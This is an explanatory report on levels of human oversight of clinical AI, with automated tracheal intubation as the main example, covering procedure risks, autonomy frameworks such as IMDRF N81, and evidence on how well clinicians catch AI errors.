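# Human-in-the-loop and human-only control of AI in clinical decisions, with automated intubation as the main example

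## What intubation involves and where AI can enter

Artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine includes software that reads scans, estimates a patient's risk of getting worse, proposes treatments and, in some devices, adjusts a treatment by itself. People disagree about how much of this work a clinician should check before it affects a patient, and about whether only clinicians should make some decisions. The answer depends a good deal on how much time the task allows, how much harm a mistake does, and whether anyone can correct it. Intubation is a hard case on all three counts because it combines a treatment decision with a fast, dangerous manual procedure.

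Intubating a patient means placing a tube through the mouth or nose into the windpipe (trachea) so that a machine or a hand-squeezed bag can push oxygen into the lungs. Anaesthetists do this routinely before surgery. Doctors in emergency departments and intensive care units do it when a patient's lungs are failing, when an unconscious patient can no longer keep the airway open, or when the circulation is failing. *Evidence-based Emergency Tracheal Intubation* (DeMasi, Casey and Semler, 2025) reports that more than 1.5 million critically ill adults are intubated each year in the United States. It also reports that serious complications are rare when patients are intubated before planned surgery, but that nearly 40% of intubations in emergency departments and intensive care units lead to low oxygen, low blood pressure or cardiac arrest.

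The procedure can kill in several ways. The drugs that make it possible also stop the patient's breathing, so the patient can run out of oxygen before the tube is in. The sedative can widen the blood vessels just as the ventilator's pressure starts to hinder the return of blood to the heart, and blood pressure may collapse. Stomach contents can run into the lungs. The tube can also slip into the gullet (oesophagus), which lies just behind the windpipe, so the oxygen goes to the stomach.

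### The steps in order

Some of these steps overlap, and a very urgent case squeezes the first three into moments.

| Step | Time available | Can the team undo an error? | Judgment or manual act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether and when | From none to over an hour | Only until the drugs go in; lost time never comes back | Judgment |
| Checking the patient's wishes | The same | Not fully: the tube can come out, but the patient has had unwanted treatment | Judgment |
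| Planning for a difficult airway | Usually minutes | Yes, until the drugs go in | Judgment |
| Giving the sedative and muscle relaxant | Seconds to inject, 45–90 seconds to work | Hardly | Judgment about drug and dose, then a simple manual act |
| Placing the tube | Often under a minute per attempt | Yes, if the team can ventilate between attempts | Manual act |
| Confirming its position | A few breaths | Yes, if someone notices within a minute or so | Judgment from a measurement |
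| Ventilating | Hours to days | Mostly | Repeated judgment; the machine does the work |
| Removing the tube | Usually hours to plan | Usually, by intubating again | Judgment, then a short manual act |

The first decision, whether and when to intubate, is often urgent. *Intubation Practices and Adverse Peri-intubation Events in Critically Ill Patients* (Russotto, Myatra and colleagues, 2021) reports on INTUBE, a study of 2,964 critically ill adults. Of these, 51.9% needed a tube without any delay and another 35.9% within the hour. A clinician who waits too long may have to intubate a patient with no oxygen in reserve, but acting too early exposes a patient who might have recovered without a tube to the dangers of the procedure. Skill in the later steps cannot correct a wrong decision at this stage. Even a perfectly placed tube is an error if the patient had refused it. Many patients cannot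 speak for themselves, and impaired brain function was the main reason for intubation in 30.5% of the INTUBE cases. The team then has to look for an earlier refusal or ask the family.

Planning means judging whether the tube will be hard to place and deciding what to do if the first attempt fails. The warning signs are imprecise. In INTUBE, 46.8% of patients had at least one anatomical feature that suggested a difficult airway, but only 4.7% needed more than two attempts. One option is to numb the throat and intubate while the patient is awake and breathing, which removes most of the time pressure. In *Awake Tracheal Intubation Is Associated with Fewer Adverse Events*, a study of 135 critical care patients, 2.2% of the awake group had an adverse event, compared with 39% of the anaesthetised group. This difference probably overstates the benefit of the awake method, because the study was small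 and observational and the anaesthetised group included eight patients with respiratory failure.

Injecting the drugs is almost irreversible. The sedative makes the patient unconscious, and the muscle relaxant paralyses them, loosening the muscles of the head and neck and keeping the vocal cords still. According to DeMasi and colleagues, paralysis lasts 6 to 10 minutes with succinylcholine and 30 to 90 minutes with rocuronium, the two usual choices. Some hospitals have sugammadex, which reverses rocuronium, but at best it restores the patient's earlier breathing, which in many of these patients was already failing.

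To place the tube, the operator slides a laryngoscope (a lit blade) over the tongue, brings the vocal cords into view and passes the tube between them. A failed attempt does little harm as long as the team can go back to pushing oxygen in through a face mask, and careful services write down the fallback plan beforehand. *Structured correction after difficult direct laryngoscopy during prehospital rapid sequence intubation* (Soti, Temesvari and colleagues, 2026) describes the Hungarian air ambulance's protocol. A crew with a poor view has up to 30 seconds to improve it, by suction, pressing on the neck or changing the blade, before it must ventilate the patient. After at most two failed attempts, the crew switches to a mask that sits over the voice box, or cuts an airway through the front of the neck.

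Clinicians confirm the tube's position mainly by detecting exhaled carbon dioxide. Because the lungs give it off steadily and the stomach does not, a sensor on the tube (a capnograph) should show a wave with every breath if the tube is in the windpipe. An unnoticed tube in the gullet can lead to cardiac arrest, brain damage or death within minutes (*Ex vivo investigation of a smart endotracheal tube for identifying esophageal intubation*). In the INTUBE study, the tube went into the gullet in 5.6% of patients, and in 68.9% of those cases the team was not using capnography.

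The wave also needs interpreting. Its absence strongly implies a misplaced tube, but its presence does not prove correct placement, according to *Combining Anatomical, Clinical, and Physiological Signs in Confirming Correct Tracheal Tube Placement*, which discusses a tube that lay outside the windpipe and still picked up exhaled gas. El-Boghdadly and Pandit (2025), in *In Response*, defend citing a report in which clinicians removed a correctly placed tube because there was no wave and the patient died, though they concede that the report is sparse in detail. A rule to remove the tube whenever the wave is absent looks easy to automate and would usually be right, but it could kill a patient when a failing heart or a faulty sensor flattens the wave.

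After that, the pace slows. Staff can change the ventilator's settings at any time, but some harm is permanent. DeMasi and colleagues report that up to half of ventilated intensive care patients develop a vocal cord injury, and that some of these injuries leave lasting scars. The decision to remove the tube depends on whether the patient can breathe and keep the airway clear without help. If the tube comes out too early, the patient may have to be intubated again, which is why *Efficacy and safety of Cook staged Extubation Set*, a meta-analysis of a device for patients with difficult airways, stresses planning the removal before surgery begins.

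### How long a patient can go without breathing

Once the muscle relaxant takes effect, the patient stops breathing and, unless someone ventilates them, depends on the oxygen already in their lungs and blood until the first breath through the tube. The safe apnoea time is the time before oxygen falls to a dangerous level. Clinicians track the oxygen level by saturation, the share of the blood's haemoglobin that carries oxygen, which is normally above 95%.

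A healthy adult given as much oxygen as possible beforehand may take nine minutes after breathing stops to fall below 80% oxygen saturation, but a child or an obese adult may take three minutes or less, according to figures cited in *Preintubation Machine-Delivered Pressure Support Ventilation With Positive End-Expiratory Pressure*. A trial protocol, *Pre- and Apnoeic high flow oxygenation for RApid sequence intubation*, cites estimates of slightly under five minutes to reach 90% for a moderately ill adult of normal size, and two and a half to three minutes for one who weighs 127 kg. The sickest patients have much less time. Gutierrez, Chittal and colleagues (2026) write in *Preoxygenation When Standard Approaches Fail* that some may tolerate only seconds without breathing. Collapsed or fluid-filled lungs store little oxygen, fever and infection use it up faster, and a weak heart delivers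 it poorly.

Clinicians can extend these limits. In *Apnoeic oxygenation in morbid obesity*, most patients went 18 minutes without breathing while receiving oxygen, the longest the trial allowed, and maintained their oxygen saturation. But specialists ran that trial in safe conditions on patients who were not emergencies. For the critically ill, DeMasi and colleagues found that extra oxygen through the nose during the attempt made little or no difference. In another trial, giving oxygen under pressure through a tight mask before the drugs reduced the share of patients with low oxygen from 18.5% to 8.1%. Ventilating patients with a hand-squeezed bag while the drugs took effect reduced it from 22.8% to 10.9% in a third.

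This limits what a human check can do. A clinician who takes half a minute to read a machine's proposal, look at the patient and approve it has used all the time in the Hungarian crew's allowance. Mask ventilation gives more time, but only in patients whom the team can ventilate that way. Case-by-case approval should therefore come before the drugs are given, when the patient will still be breathing if the clinician refuses the proposal. Once the patient is paralysed, a clinician can watch the machine and stop it, but stopping it is safe only if somebody takes over at once.

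### What clinicians achieve now

Russotto and colleagues enrolled consecutive patients at 197 sites in 29 countries between October 2018 and July 2019, excluding those who had already had a cardiac arrest or were intubated for general anaesthesia. Within 30 minutes of the start of intubation, 45.2% had at least one major adverse event. The circulation became unstable in 42.6%, oxygen saturation fell below 80% in 9.3%, and 3.1% had a cardiac arrest. Nearly half of the patients who had a cardiac arrest died.

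The 45.2% figure is easy to misread because instability included any new or increased use of a drug to raise blood pressure. This happened in about nine in ten of the unstable cases, and some of those patients would probably have needed the drug anyway. The hospitals were also a convenience sample and reported their own events. Other studies have found lower rates of cardiac arrest. The review *Major Adverse Events Associated With Emergency Endotracheal Intubation in Adult Patients* lists 1.0% in an American registry of 15,776 emergency patients and 1.8% in a Taiwanese study.

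Researchers usually judge the manual part by first-pass success, the correct placement of the tube on the first attempt. The rate in INTUBE was 79.8%. *Video versus Direct Laryngoscopy for Tracheal Intubation of Critically Ill Adults* (Prekker, Driver and colleagues, 2023) reports the DEVICE trial, which tested whether a camera improves this rate. Investigators at 17 American emergency departments and intensive care units randomly assigned 1,417 patients to intubation with either a direct laryngoscope, with which the operator looks down the throat, or a video laryngoscope, which shows the view on a screen. First-pass success was 85.1% with video and 70.8% with direct laryngoscopy, and the investigators stopped the trial early because of this difference.

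Severe complications were about equally common with video (21.4%) and direct laryngoscopy (20.9%), but the trial was too small to establish whether the rates differ. It counted complications only until two minutes after intubation, which partly explains why its rates are so far below INTUBE's. Trainees performed more than 90% of the procedures. The benefit of video appeared largest among operators with fewer than 25 previous intubations, at 26.1 percentage points. Among those with more than 100, the benefit was 5.9 points, which could be due to chance.

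The human baseline also varies by setting. Soti and colleagues report 92.8% first-pass success for the Hungarian helicopter crews, which include a doctor. Brenne, Brünjes and colleagues (2025), in *Success of airway management in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest using different devices*, found a rate of 62.3% for tubes placed during resuscitation in one German county. A machine that succeeded 80% of the time would appear worse than the Hungarian crews but better than the German ones, though a fair comparison would need similar patients.

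### Informing, recommending and acting

AI could enter at any of the steps, and its role matters as much as the step. When a sedative is being dosed, software could provide information by showing how far the patient's blood pressure is likely to fall, leaving the clinician to decide what to do. It could also recommend a dose, such as half the usual amount, which the clinician can accept or reject. Or it could act directly by running the pump that injects the drug.

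DEVICE gives some idea of what better information can do by itself, although a video laryngoscope needs no AI. The camera improves the view and leaves every choice and movement to the operator. Failures caused by a poor view fell from 17.3% to 3.7%, but failures to insert the tube were about 7% in both groups. Software that only labelled the vocal cords on the screen might well have the same limit.

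The three overlap in practice. An alarm that sounds when a risk score passes a threshold only conveys information, but staff may well treat it as advice to intubate. A recommendation that arrives when the patient has 30 seconds of oxygen left is close to an action, because nobody has time to check it.

The phrase "automated intubation" blurs these differences. Ohio State University's *Automated Endotracheal Intubation*, a page promoting a device, uses it for a mechanism that guides the tube into the airway, and cites the 45.2% complication rate to show why the device is needed. But most of those complications were disturbances of the circulation, and 43.2% of the INTUBE patients had a major event even when the first attempt succeeded. If all patients had done as well as that group, the overall rate would have been only two percentage points lower. Better placement might still prevent some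 of the worst outcomes, since repeated attempts were associated with more severe low oxygen and more cardiac arrests, but it would not help a patient who should not have been intubated. Prediction models estimate who will need a tube and leave its placement to a clinician. Readers therefore need to know which step the machine has taken over in any "automated intubation": the decision to intubate, the drugs, the passage of the tube, or the check that it is in the windpipe.

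## Levels of human control over clinical AI

Two machines that automate the same step of an intubation can give the clinician very different levels of control. One might act only after the clinician approves, while the other goes ahead unless somebody stops it. Engineers, ethicists and regulators have all named these arrangements, but they use the names differently.

### Five arrangements

Under human-only control, clinicians alone decide and act, and AI doesn't recommend or perform any step. In intubation, for example, a doctor examines a patient with failing lungs, asks the family about the patient's earlier wishes, chooses the drugs and inserts the breathing tube.

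With a human in the loop, the AI recommends an action, and a clinician must approve it before anyone carries it out. For example, software might use a patient's blood pressure and oxygen level to recommend intubation within the hour, with half the usual dose of sedative. Nobody prepares the sedative until the doctor agrees, and the doctor can refuse or change the plan.

With a human on the loop, the AI acts without case-by-case approval while a clinician watches and can stop it. For example, a robot could insert the tube by itself while an anaesthetist watches on a screen, with a face mask ready. An anaesthetist who only reads a log afterwards, or who can see the robot but cannot stop it, is not on the loop.

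Conditional autonomy means that the AI completes certain cases alone and passes the rest to a clinician. Before planned surgery, software could assess each patient's airway from photographs, put patients whose airways look easy on the routine list and refer the others to an anaesthetist. The anaesthetist then sees only the referred cases, so nobody reviews how the software sorted the patients. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), warns against assuming that a system will hand over unusual cases. Even a system that detects high uncertainty may carry on if its designers gave it no explicit way to defer to a person. Patients with difficult airways that look easy are most at risk, because the software would not refer them to an anaesthetist.

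Under full autonomy, the AI's output takes effect with no clinician reviewing or supervising the case. In the extreme case, a machine would decide that a casualty needs intubation, inject the drugs and place the tube with no clinician present. A ventilator that changed its own settings all night with nobody assigned to check them would also be fully autonomous.

### Where the terms come from

Much of this vocabulary comes from research on how people work with automated machinery. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) built on an earlier ten-level scale by Sheridan and Verplank. SKYbrary, an online aviation safety library, includes a version of the scale in a discussion of air traffic control. At level 1 the human does everything. At level 2 the computer suggests several ways to do the task, at level 3 it ranks them, and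 at level 4 it recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the human approves. At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto the action and goes ahead if there is no veto. At level 7 it acts and must inform the human, and at level 8 it acts and informs the human only on request.

Level 5 is human-in-the-loop control, and level 6 is human-on-the-loop control. Level 5 software displays a dose of sedative and waits for the doctor to approve it. Level 6 software displays the same dose and injects it after ten seconds unless the doctor presses "cancel". The two screens could look almost identical, but if the doctor turns away for ten seconds to clear the patient's mouth, only the level 6 software will sedate the patient.

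The 2000 paper also divided automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level. An intubation system might measure the patient's oxygen and predict a fall in blood pressure by itself, recommend a dose to the doctor, and leave the injection to a person. One label for the whole system would hide those differences, so it is safer to apply the terms to a single step. Critics of the ten-level scale have objected that it assumes more automation always means less human control. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than he expected.

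The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in 2019 by an expert group set up by the European Commission, did much to establish the distinction between human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command in AI policy. Their passage on *Human Agency and Oversight* defines human-in-the-loop as the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle, which it says is "neither possible nor desirable" in many cases. It defines human-on-the-loop as the capability for humans to intervene during the system's design cycle and monitor its operation.

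The 2019 wording is looser than the meaning used here. An engineer who helped design an intubating robot and now reviews its results every month could arguably satisfy it, despite being unable to stop a tube from going into the esophagus. A diagram by the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) comes closer to what matters at the bedside. In it, the AI acts independently while a human supervises and intervenes if necessary.

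### Human-in-command is a power over deployment

Human-in-command means that people decide whether, where and within what limits to use an AI system. In *Beyond "Human in the Loop"*, Chen, the chief technology officer of the education nonprofit BioLiterate, argues that the three terms describe different kinds of oversight at different points in a system's life. He considers it a misunderstanding to treat human-in-command as a stricter level of control than human-in-the-loop. In healthcare he assigns the command role to the organisation, because a bad decision to deploy a system can cause serious harm, for example if nobody has properly tested it on the kind of patients the hospital treats.

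A hospital committee can choose any of the five arrangements without having a member at the bedside. For example, it chooses human-on-the-loop if it permits a tube-placing robot for planned surgery on adults, requires an anaesthetist in the room, and keeps the right to withdraw the robot. A ban on AI would result in human-only control.

A hospital can also lose command of a system while doctors keep bedside control. For example, a supplier's update might make dosing software start proposing doses for children without anyone at the hospital agreeing to it. The hospital has then lost command of the software, even if a doctor still approves every dose. Command and approval of individual cases can each exist without the other, so they do not belong on one scale. AMIA's diagram also separates them. It arranges human-in, human-on and human-out-of-the-loop by decreasing oversight, and puts the choice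 of use cases, accountability and monitoring in a separate "governance loop".

The 2019 wording blurs this a little, because it counts the decision not to use a system "in a particular situation" as part of human-in-command. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act similarly requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to decide not to use it in any particular situation. At the bedside, a doctor could exercise this command for a single patient by setting the software aside, which changes the arrangement for that patient to human-only control. In an intubation, the doctor has to do this before the drugs are given.

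### The regulators' four degrees of autonomy

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators develop common concepts, published its own vocabulary in January 2025. The document is *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), or N81 for short. It describes autonomy as a spectrum of capacities to operate independently of a user's direction, intervention and oversight, and names four degrees:

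- Non-autonomous: the user considers the software's output while making a decision or taking an action.
- Supervised: the output affects care without the user having to approve it, but the user supervises and can intervene or stop the device.
- Conditionally autonomous: the output affects care without a user in the loop only in certain cases. IMDRF gives the example of software that filters out normal findings by itself and sends abnormal ones to a clinician.
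- Autonomous: the output affects the next clinical action or decision without any user intervention.

A device can be autonomous in this sense without moving anything. For example, software that checks an X-ray and records a breathing tube as correctly placed is autonomous if the staff proceed on that record and nobody else looks at the image. IMDRF treats the degree of autonomy as one of many features that affect a product's risk, and it lets manufacturers use other terms as long as they convey the same information.

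The definitions depend on what the "user" does, and the user may be a patient or a relative. IMDRF therefore suggests describing autonomy for clinical users. This helps in cases such as Babylon Health's symptom checker, which gave advice directly to patients of a British general-practice service and which EDPS discusses as an example of failed automation. If the patient is the user, the software might pass as non-autonomous, because the patient can weigh the advice and decide whether to act on it. From a clinician's perspective, it looks much closer to full autonomy, since the advice could reach the patient before any clinician had seen the case.

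| Term used here | Nearest degree in N81 | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Human-only control, strict sense | None | No AI output enters the decision |
| Human-only control, weaker sense | Non-autonomous | The AI informs but does not recommend |
| Human-in-the-loop | Non-autonomous | N81's degree is wider: it also covers information without a proposal |
| Human-on-the-loop | Supervised | Close |
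| Conditional autonomy | Conditionally autonomous | Close |
| Full autonomy | Autonomous | Close, if the missing user is a clinician |
| Human-in-command | None | A power over deployment |

Human-only control in the strict sense lies outside N81's scale because all four degrees describe what happens to a software output, and here no AI output enters the decision. Ordinary equipment complicates this slightly because the capnograph on the breathing tube may also contain software, and IMDRF lists processed waveforms among the outputs of medical software. The strict sense therefore excludes AI from the decision but still allows the capnograph, which would itself count as non-autonomous.

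N81 characterises software, so a category for decisions made without software would be of little use in it. Hospitals and legislatures do need a name for that arrangement, because many people want it. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of about 1,500 Swiss adults in early 2022 and about 1,500 in mid-2023, using four levels of control from human-only decisions to fully autonomous AI. Support for human-only decisions rose from 18% to 26% between the surveys. These figures cover several kinds of decision and do not measure opinion about intubation, but a scale that begins with AI assistance would leave out about a quarter of the answers in the second survey.

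### What human-only control covers

In the weaker sense of human-only control, AI may supply information but does not recommend or act. For example, it might sharpen the image from a video laryngoscope or outline the vocal cords on the screen. IMDRF's list of output types helps to define this boundary by separating data for medical use, such as measurements, cleaned-up images and outlines of organs, from clinical interpretations, such as a diagnosis, a probability or a recommended dose.

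A risk score falls between the two. A display showing a 90% chance that the patient will need intubation within the hour doesn't recommend an action, but IMDRF counts a probability as an interpretation. A hospital that reserves the decision to intubate for humans should therefore state whether its doctors may see such scores before they decide. Otherwise, two wards could follow the same rule while only one shows its doctors the scores.

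Control of a decision is also separate from control of its execution. If a doctor decides to intubate, chooses the drug dose and sets a pump to inject it, the decision is human-only even though a machine carries out part of it. A doctor who accepts software's recommendation to intubate and places the tube by hand controls all of the execution, but the judgment began with the software. People who object to machines deciding who goes on a ventilator may accept the pump, while people who fear a robot placing the tube may accept the recommendation. A demand for "human control of intubation" can reflect either concern, and the two require different safeguards.

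### Three tests

A manufacturer's or hospital's label for a control arrangement may not match how it works. Three questions are usually enough to identify the actual level of human control: what happens if the clinician does nothing, what happens if someone switches the machine off, and who formed the first judgment about the patient.

| Arrangement | The clinician does nothing | Someone switches the machine off | First judgment |
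|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only control (strict) | Nothing happens to the patient | Nothing changes | Clinician |
| Human-in-the-loop | Nothing happens to the patient | The clinician decides without a proposal | AI |
| Human-on-the-loop | The AI's action goes ahead | The supervising clinician must take over | AI |
| Conditional autonomy | The AI completes its own cases; the others wait | Every case goes to a clinician | AI, including the choice of which cases to refer |
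| Full autonomy | The AI's action goes ahead | The work stops, perhaps unnoticed | AI |

Levels 5 and 6 on the older scale differ in what happens when the clinician does nothing. At level 5 the machine waits for approval, while at level 6 it acts unless someone objects. This distinction does not show which default is safer. A patient who is running out of oxygen can die while a proposal waits for approval, or because the machine gave a paralysing drug before anyone had time to refuse it.

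Human-on-the-loop control and full autonomy look the same while the clinician does nothing, but only the first has someone ready to take over if the machine is switched off. If a robot stops halfway through an intubation, a supervising anaesthetist pulls back the tube and ventilates the patient through a mask. Without a supervisor, the patient has only the oxygen already in the lungs. A "stop" button alone therefore does not put a human on the loop, because the person pressing it must also be able to take over within the patient's safe apnoea time.

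Asking who makes the first judgment distinguishes a clinician who reviews an AI's plan from one who makes a plan and then consults the AI. The other two tests hardly distinguish them, because both clinicians can refuse the AI's advice and carry on if the machine fails. They may still reach different decisions, because a recommendation can frame the options before the clinician has considered any. The EDPS warns that this can happen even when a person formally makes the final decision.

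### Applying the tests to unclear cases

An alarm that sounds when oxygen saturation falls below a threshold set by staff seems harmless on all three tests. The machine does nothing to the patient if the nurse ignores the alarm, the nurse can still watch the patient directly if someone switches it off, and the alarm only passes on information. An alarm that sounds when AI predicts respiratory failure includes a first judgment. If it also proposes intubation, control becomes human-in-the-loop.

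Silence is harder to classify because the level of human control depends on what the staff do when the alarm does not sound. If the staff of a busy ward stop checking patients for whom it has not sounded, the software is clearing those patients by itself and referring the rest, which IMDRF describes as conditional autonomy. This is true even if the manufacturer sold the alarm as an aid, though it would still be one on a ward where nurses keep up their own rounds.

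A pre-filled order that needs one click is formally human-in-the-loop. Software enters the sedative, the muscle relaxant and both doses, but neither drug is given until the doctor signs. If the software fails, the doctor writes the order unaided. However, the software selects the drugs and doses first, and a single click is poor evidence that the doctor has judged them independently. EDPS cites a term from earlier research, "quasi-automation", for human decisions influenced by a system's recommendations. Its example is from Durham, England, where police officers made the final decisions about suspects but frequently followed an algorithm's estimate of the risk of reoffending.

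The EDPS proposes that where people rely heavily on recommendations, an organisation should presume that the process is automated and oversee it accordingly. That seems a sensible precaution for the one-click order, but it does not change the classification, because the click still prevents an injection that nobody has authorised, and a doctor who knows the patient is allergic can still refuse. Experiments can measure how often clinicians catch such errors. If the order instead went through after 20 seconds without an objection, the classification would change and the doctor would be on the loop.

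When a robot steers the tube and a doctor advances it, the level of human control differs between the two parts of the task. The forward movement is under human control, because the tube stops if the doctor stops pushing. The steering is human-on-the-loop, or "supervised" in N81's terms, rather than human-in-the-loop, because the robot bends the tip without waiting for approval and the doctor can only halt or withdraw the tube. If the steering fails, the doctor has to guide the tube by hand or pull it out and ventilate the patient. The decision to intubate may have involved no AI at all. A single scale of automation describes this case poorly, since the robot does much of the work but the doctor can easily stop the tube.

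When a clinician decides before seeing the AI's answer, the decision up to that point is human-only, even in the strict sense, provided no other AI output was visible. If the clinician then reads the answer and may change course, AI output has entered the final decision, and the arrangement becomes non-autonomous on N81's scale. It still differs from human-in-the-loop control as defined here, because the clinician proposes and the AI checks. If the software could block the order whenever its answer differed from the clinician's, the clinician would need its approval to proceed, and none of the usual terms describes that arrangement.

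### "AI-in-the-loop"

Some researchers think "human-in-the-loop" is the wrong name for most of the systems it is used for. Cheng and Cheng (2026) take up this objection, which they credit to Natarajan and colleagues, in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, a paper on software agents that carry out tasks for organisations. They write that in many systems called "human-in-the-loop", a human makes the decision and the AI only supplies analysis or advice, so "AI-in-the-loop" describes them better. They reserve "human-in-the-loop" for systems in which the AI drives the decision and brings in a human selectively, to approve, correct or handle exceptions.

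The objection is right that "human-in-the-loop" is used inconsistently. Baumann and colleagues describe it as an arrangement in which the human keeps primary authority over the decision, which is almost the reverse of Cheng and Cheng's definition. A reader who sees the phrase in a hospital policy cannot tell from the words alone which meaning is intended.

The level of human control also affects how to test a system. If a doctor decides and software advises, evaluators need to know whether doctors make better decisions with the advice than without it. The main dangers are that doctors misread the advice or rely on it too much. A trial that reported only how accurately a model predicts the need for intubation would therefore leave out most of what a hospital needs to know about an advisory system. If software drives the decision, its own error rate matters much more directly.

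Cheng and Cheng's vocabulary has a drawback in medicine, however. Their human-in-the-loop systems involve people only in some cases, so the AI can complete routine cases that no human sees, an arrangement labeled conditional autonomy in this report. A patient who hears that there is a "human in the loop" would probably assume that somebody had looked at their own case, so it seems wise to reserve the phrase for arrangements in which a person looks at every case.

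The distinction behind "AI-in-the-loop" is still worth keeping, and it depends on whether the doctor or the AI makes the first judgment. AI is in the loop when a doctor already considering intubation asks software for the likely fall in blood pressure, whereas a doctor who opens a finished plan and signs it is a human in the loop. N81 classifies both as "non-autonomous" because a user considers the output before acting.

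Systems can also move between these arrangements over time. Cheng and Cheng suggest that when people repeatedly approve similar actions, the organisation may be able to automate those actions safely. In a hospital, a long run of approvals could mean that the software's proposals were good, or that tired doctors had stopped reading them. The approval record looks the same either way, so a hospital would need to check patient outcomes in the approved cases before removing the approval step.

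## How well clinicians catch AI errors

A clinician's approval protects the patient only if the clinician can tell the AI's wrong answers from its right ones. A clinician who misses a wrong answer fails to prevent the harm, and one who rejects a right answer causes harm that the AI alone would have avoided. Researchers have measured both kinds of mistake, mostly by giving doctors written cases or stored images, and much less often during patient care.

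### What a reviewer needs

Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that oversight works only if the overseer can change the outcome (causal power), knows enough about the system and the situation (epistemic access), controls their own attention and actions (self-control), and wants to do the job properly (fitting intentions). Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, build on this by dividing the work into monitoring and intervening. To monitor, overseers must have access to the relevant signs, notice them, and interpret them correctly. To intervene, they need the authority and skill to act, and the action must still be feasible.

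If software in an emergency department proposes intubating a drowsy patient with half the usual dose of sedative, the doctor who has to approve this needs time to examine the patient before the drugs go in. She also needs information that does not come from the software, such as how hard the patient is working to breathe or what a relative knows about the patient's earlier wishes. If she sees only the proposal and the software's reasons for it, she can check whether the reasons support the proposal but not whether they are true. Similarly, once the tube is in, a screen that reads "tube confirmed" gives an anaesthetist nothing to check unless it also shows the carbon dioxide wave.

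The doctor must also be competent, which here means knowing both airways and the software's usual mistakes. She must have the authority to refuse the proposal without asking permission, and then to treat the patient without the software.

Gaube and colleagues point out that productivity targets can reward staff for accepting AI output quickly, and that people are bad at watching passively for long periods. More accurate AI may make people less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with higher-quality AI read job applications less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with deliberately imperfect AI.

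If a hospital neglects one of these conditions, clinicians will still sign every order. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm, and may be blamed for it, but lack the means to prevent it. Clinicians also can't detect some errors by reviewing one case at a time. If an update doubled the rate of wrong doses from 1% to 2%, a doctor who approves three orders a week would probably never notice the change, so somebody has to review the results for many patients together.

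### The error formula

For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether the tube is in the windpipe, three rates determine whether review helps. Let *e* be the share of cases in which the AI is wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the clinician catches, and *f* the share of the AI's correct answers that the clinician wrongly overrides. After review, the remaining errors are those the clinician missed plus those the clinician introduced:

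final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Review improves on the AI alone only if this total is less than *e*, which happens when *f* is below *ec*/(1 − *e*).

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, the AI is wrong in 100 and the clinician catches 60 of those errors, leaving 40. If the clinician also overrides 5% of the 900 correct answers, that adds 45 errors, and the final error rate is 8.5%. If the clinician overrides 8% of them, that adds 72 errors, and the final rate is 11.2%, which is worse than the 10% rate without review. Review breaks even when the clinician overrides about 6.7% of correct answers (*f*).

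Put more simply, the condition is that more than half of the clinician's overrides must be right. The first clinician overrides 105 answers and is right on 60 of them (57%). The second overrides 132 and is right on the same 60 (45%). A hospital can therefore check the condition by auditing only the overrides, provided it eventually learns the correct answers.

As the AI becomes more accurate, the clinician can override fewer of its correct answers before review does more harm than good. If the AI is wrong in 2% of cases and the clinician still catches 60% of its errors, the limit is about 1.2% of the correct answers.

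Comparing the result with that of a clinician working alone also requires the clinician's own error rate. The table is based on the assumptions that this rate is 15% and that the clinician's errors are unrelated to the AI's.

| What the clinician does with the AI's answer | Errors caught (*c*) | Correct answers overridden (*f*) | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 10% |
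| Reviews, with few false objections | 60% | 5% | 8.5% |
| Reviews, with more false objections | 60% | 8% | 11.2% |
| Ignores it and decides alone | 85% | 15% | 15% |

The clinician who ignores the AI catches the most AI errors but has the worst result, so a high catch rate means little by itself. The third row explains much of the confusion about this subject. A study that compared only assisted with unassisted clinicians would show the error rate falling from 15% to 11.2%, but would not show that the AI alone was wrong in only 10% of cases. If the clinician's own error rate were 8%, working alone would lead to fewer errors than any of the approaches in the first three rows.

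The formula counts every override of a wrong answer as a correction, but a doctor who rightly rejects a dose may choose another wrong one. It also counts all errors equally. When software reports that a tube is in the windpipe, wrongly accepting the report can be fatal, while wrongly rejecting it usually means another attempt. If a hospital considers one missed tube in the gullet as bad as ten needless removals, the clinician can override ten times as many correct reports as the formula allows before review does more harm than good.

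### Teams compared with either partner alone

In most experiments, people working with AI do better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person and the AI alone. The largest collection of these experiments is *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating meta-analysis that covers medicine and many other kinds of work. Across 1,955 measured effects, people with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized improvement. For 171 of these effects, the experimenters also tested the AI alone, and the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person and the AI alone. The results varied widely between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any one task.

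*Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) reanalysed two studies in which clinicians judged the same cases with and without AI, giving 8,723 judgments in six settings. It scored the probability that each clinician or model assigned to the diagnosis, so a confident wrong answer scored worse than a hesitant one. The model alone scored best in all six settings, followed by clinicians with AI and then clinicians without it. Some clinicians saw the same case twice and may have remembered it, which could have affected the comparison between clinicians with and without AI.

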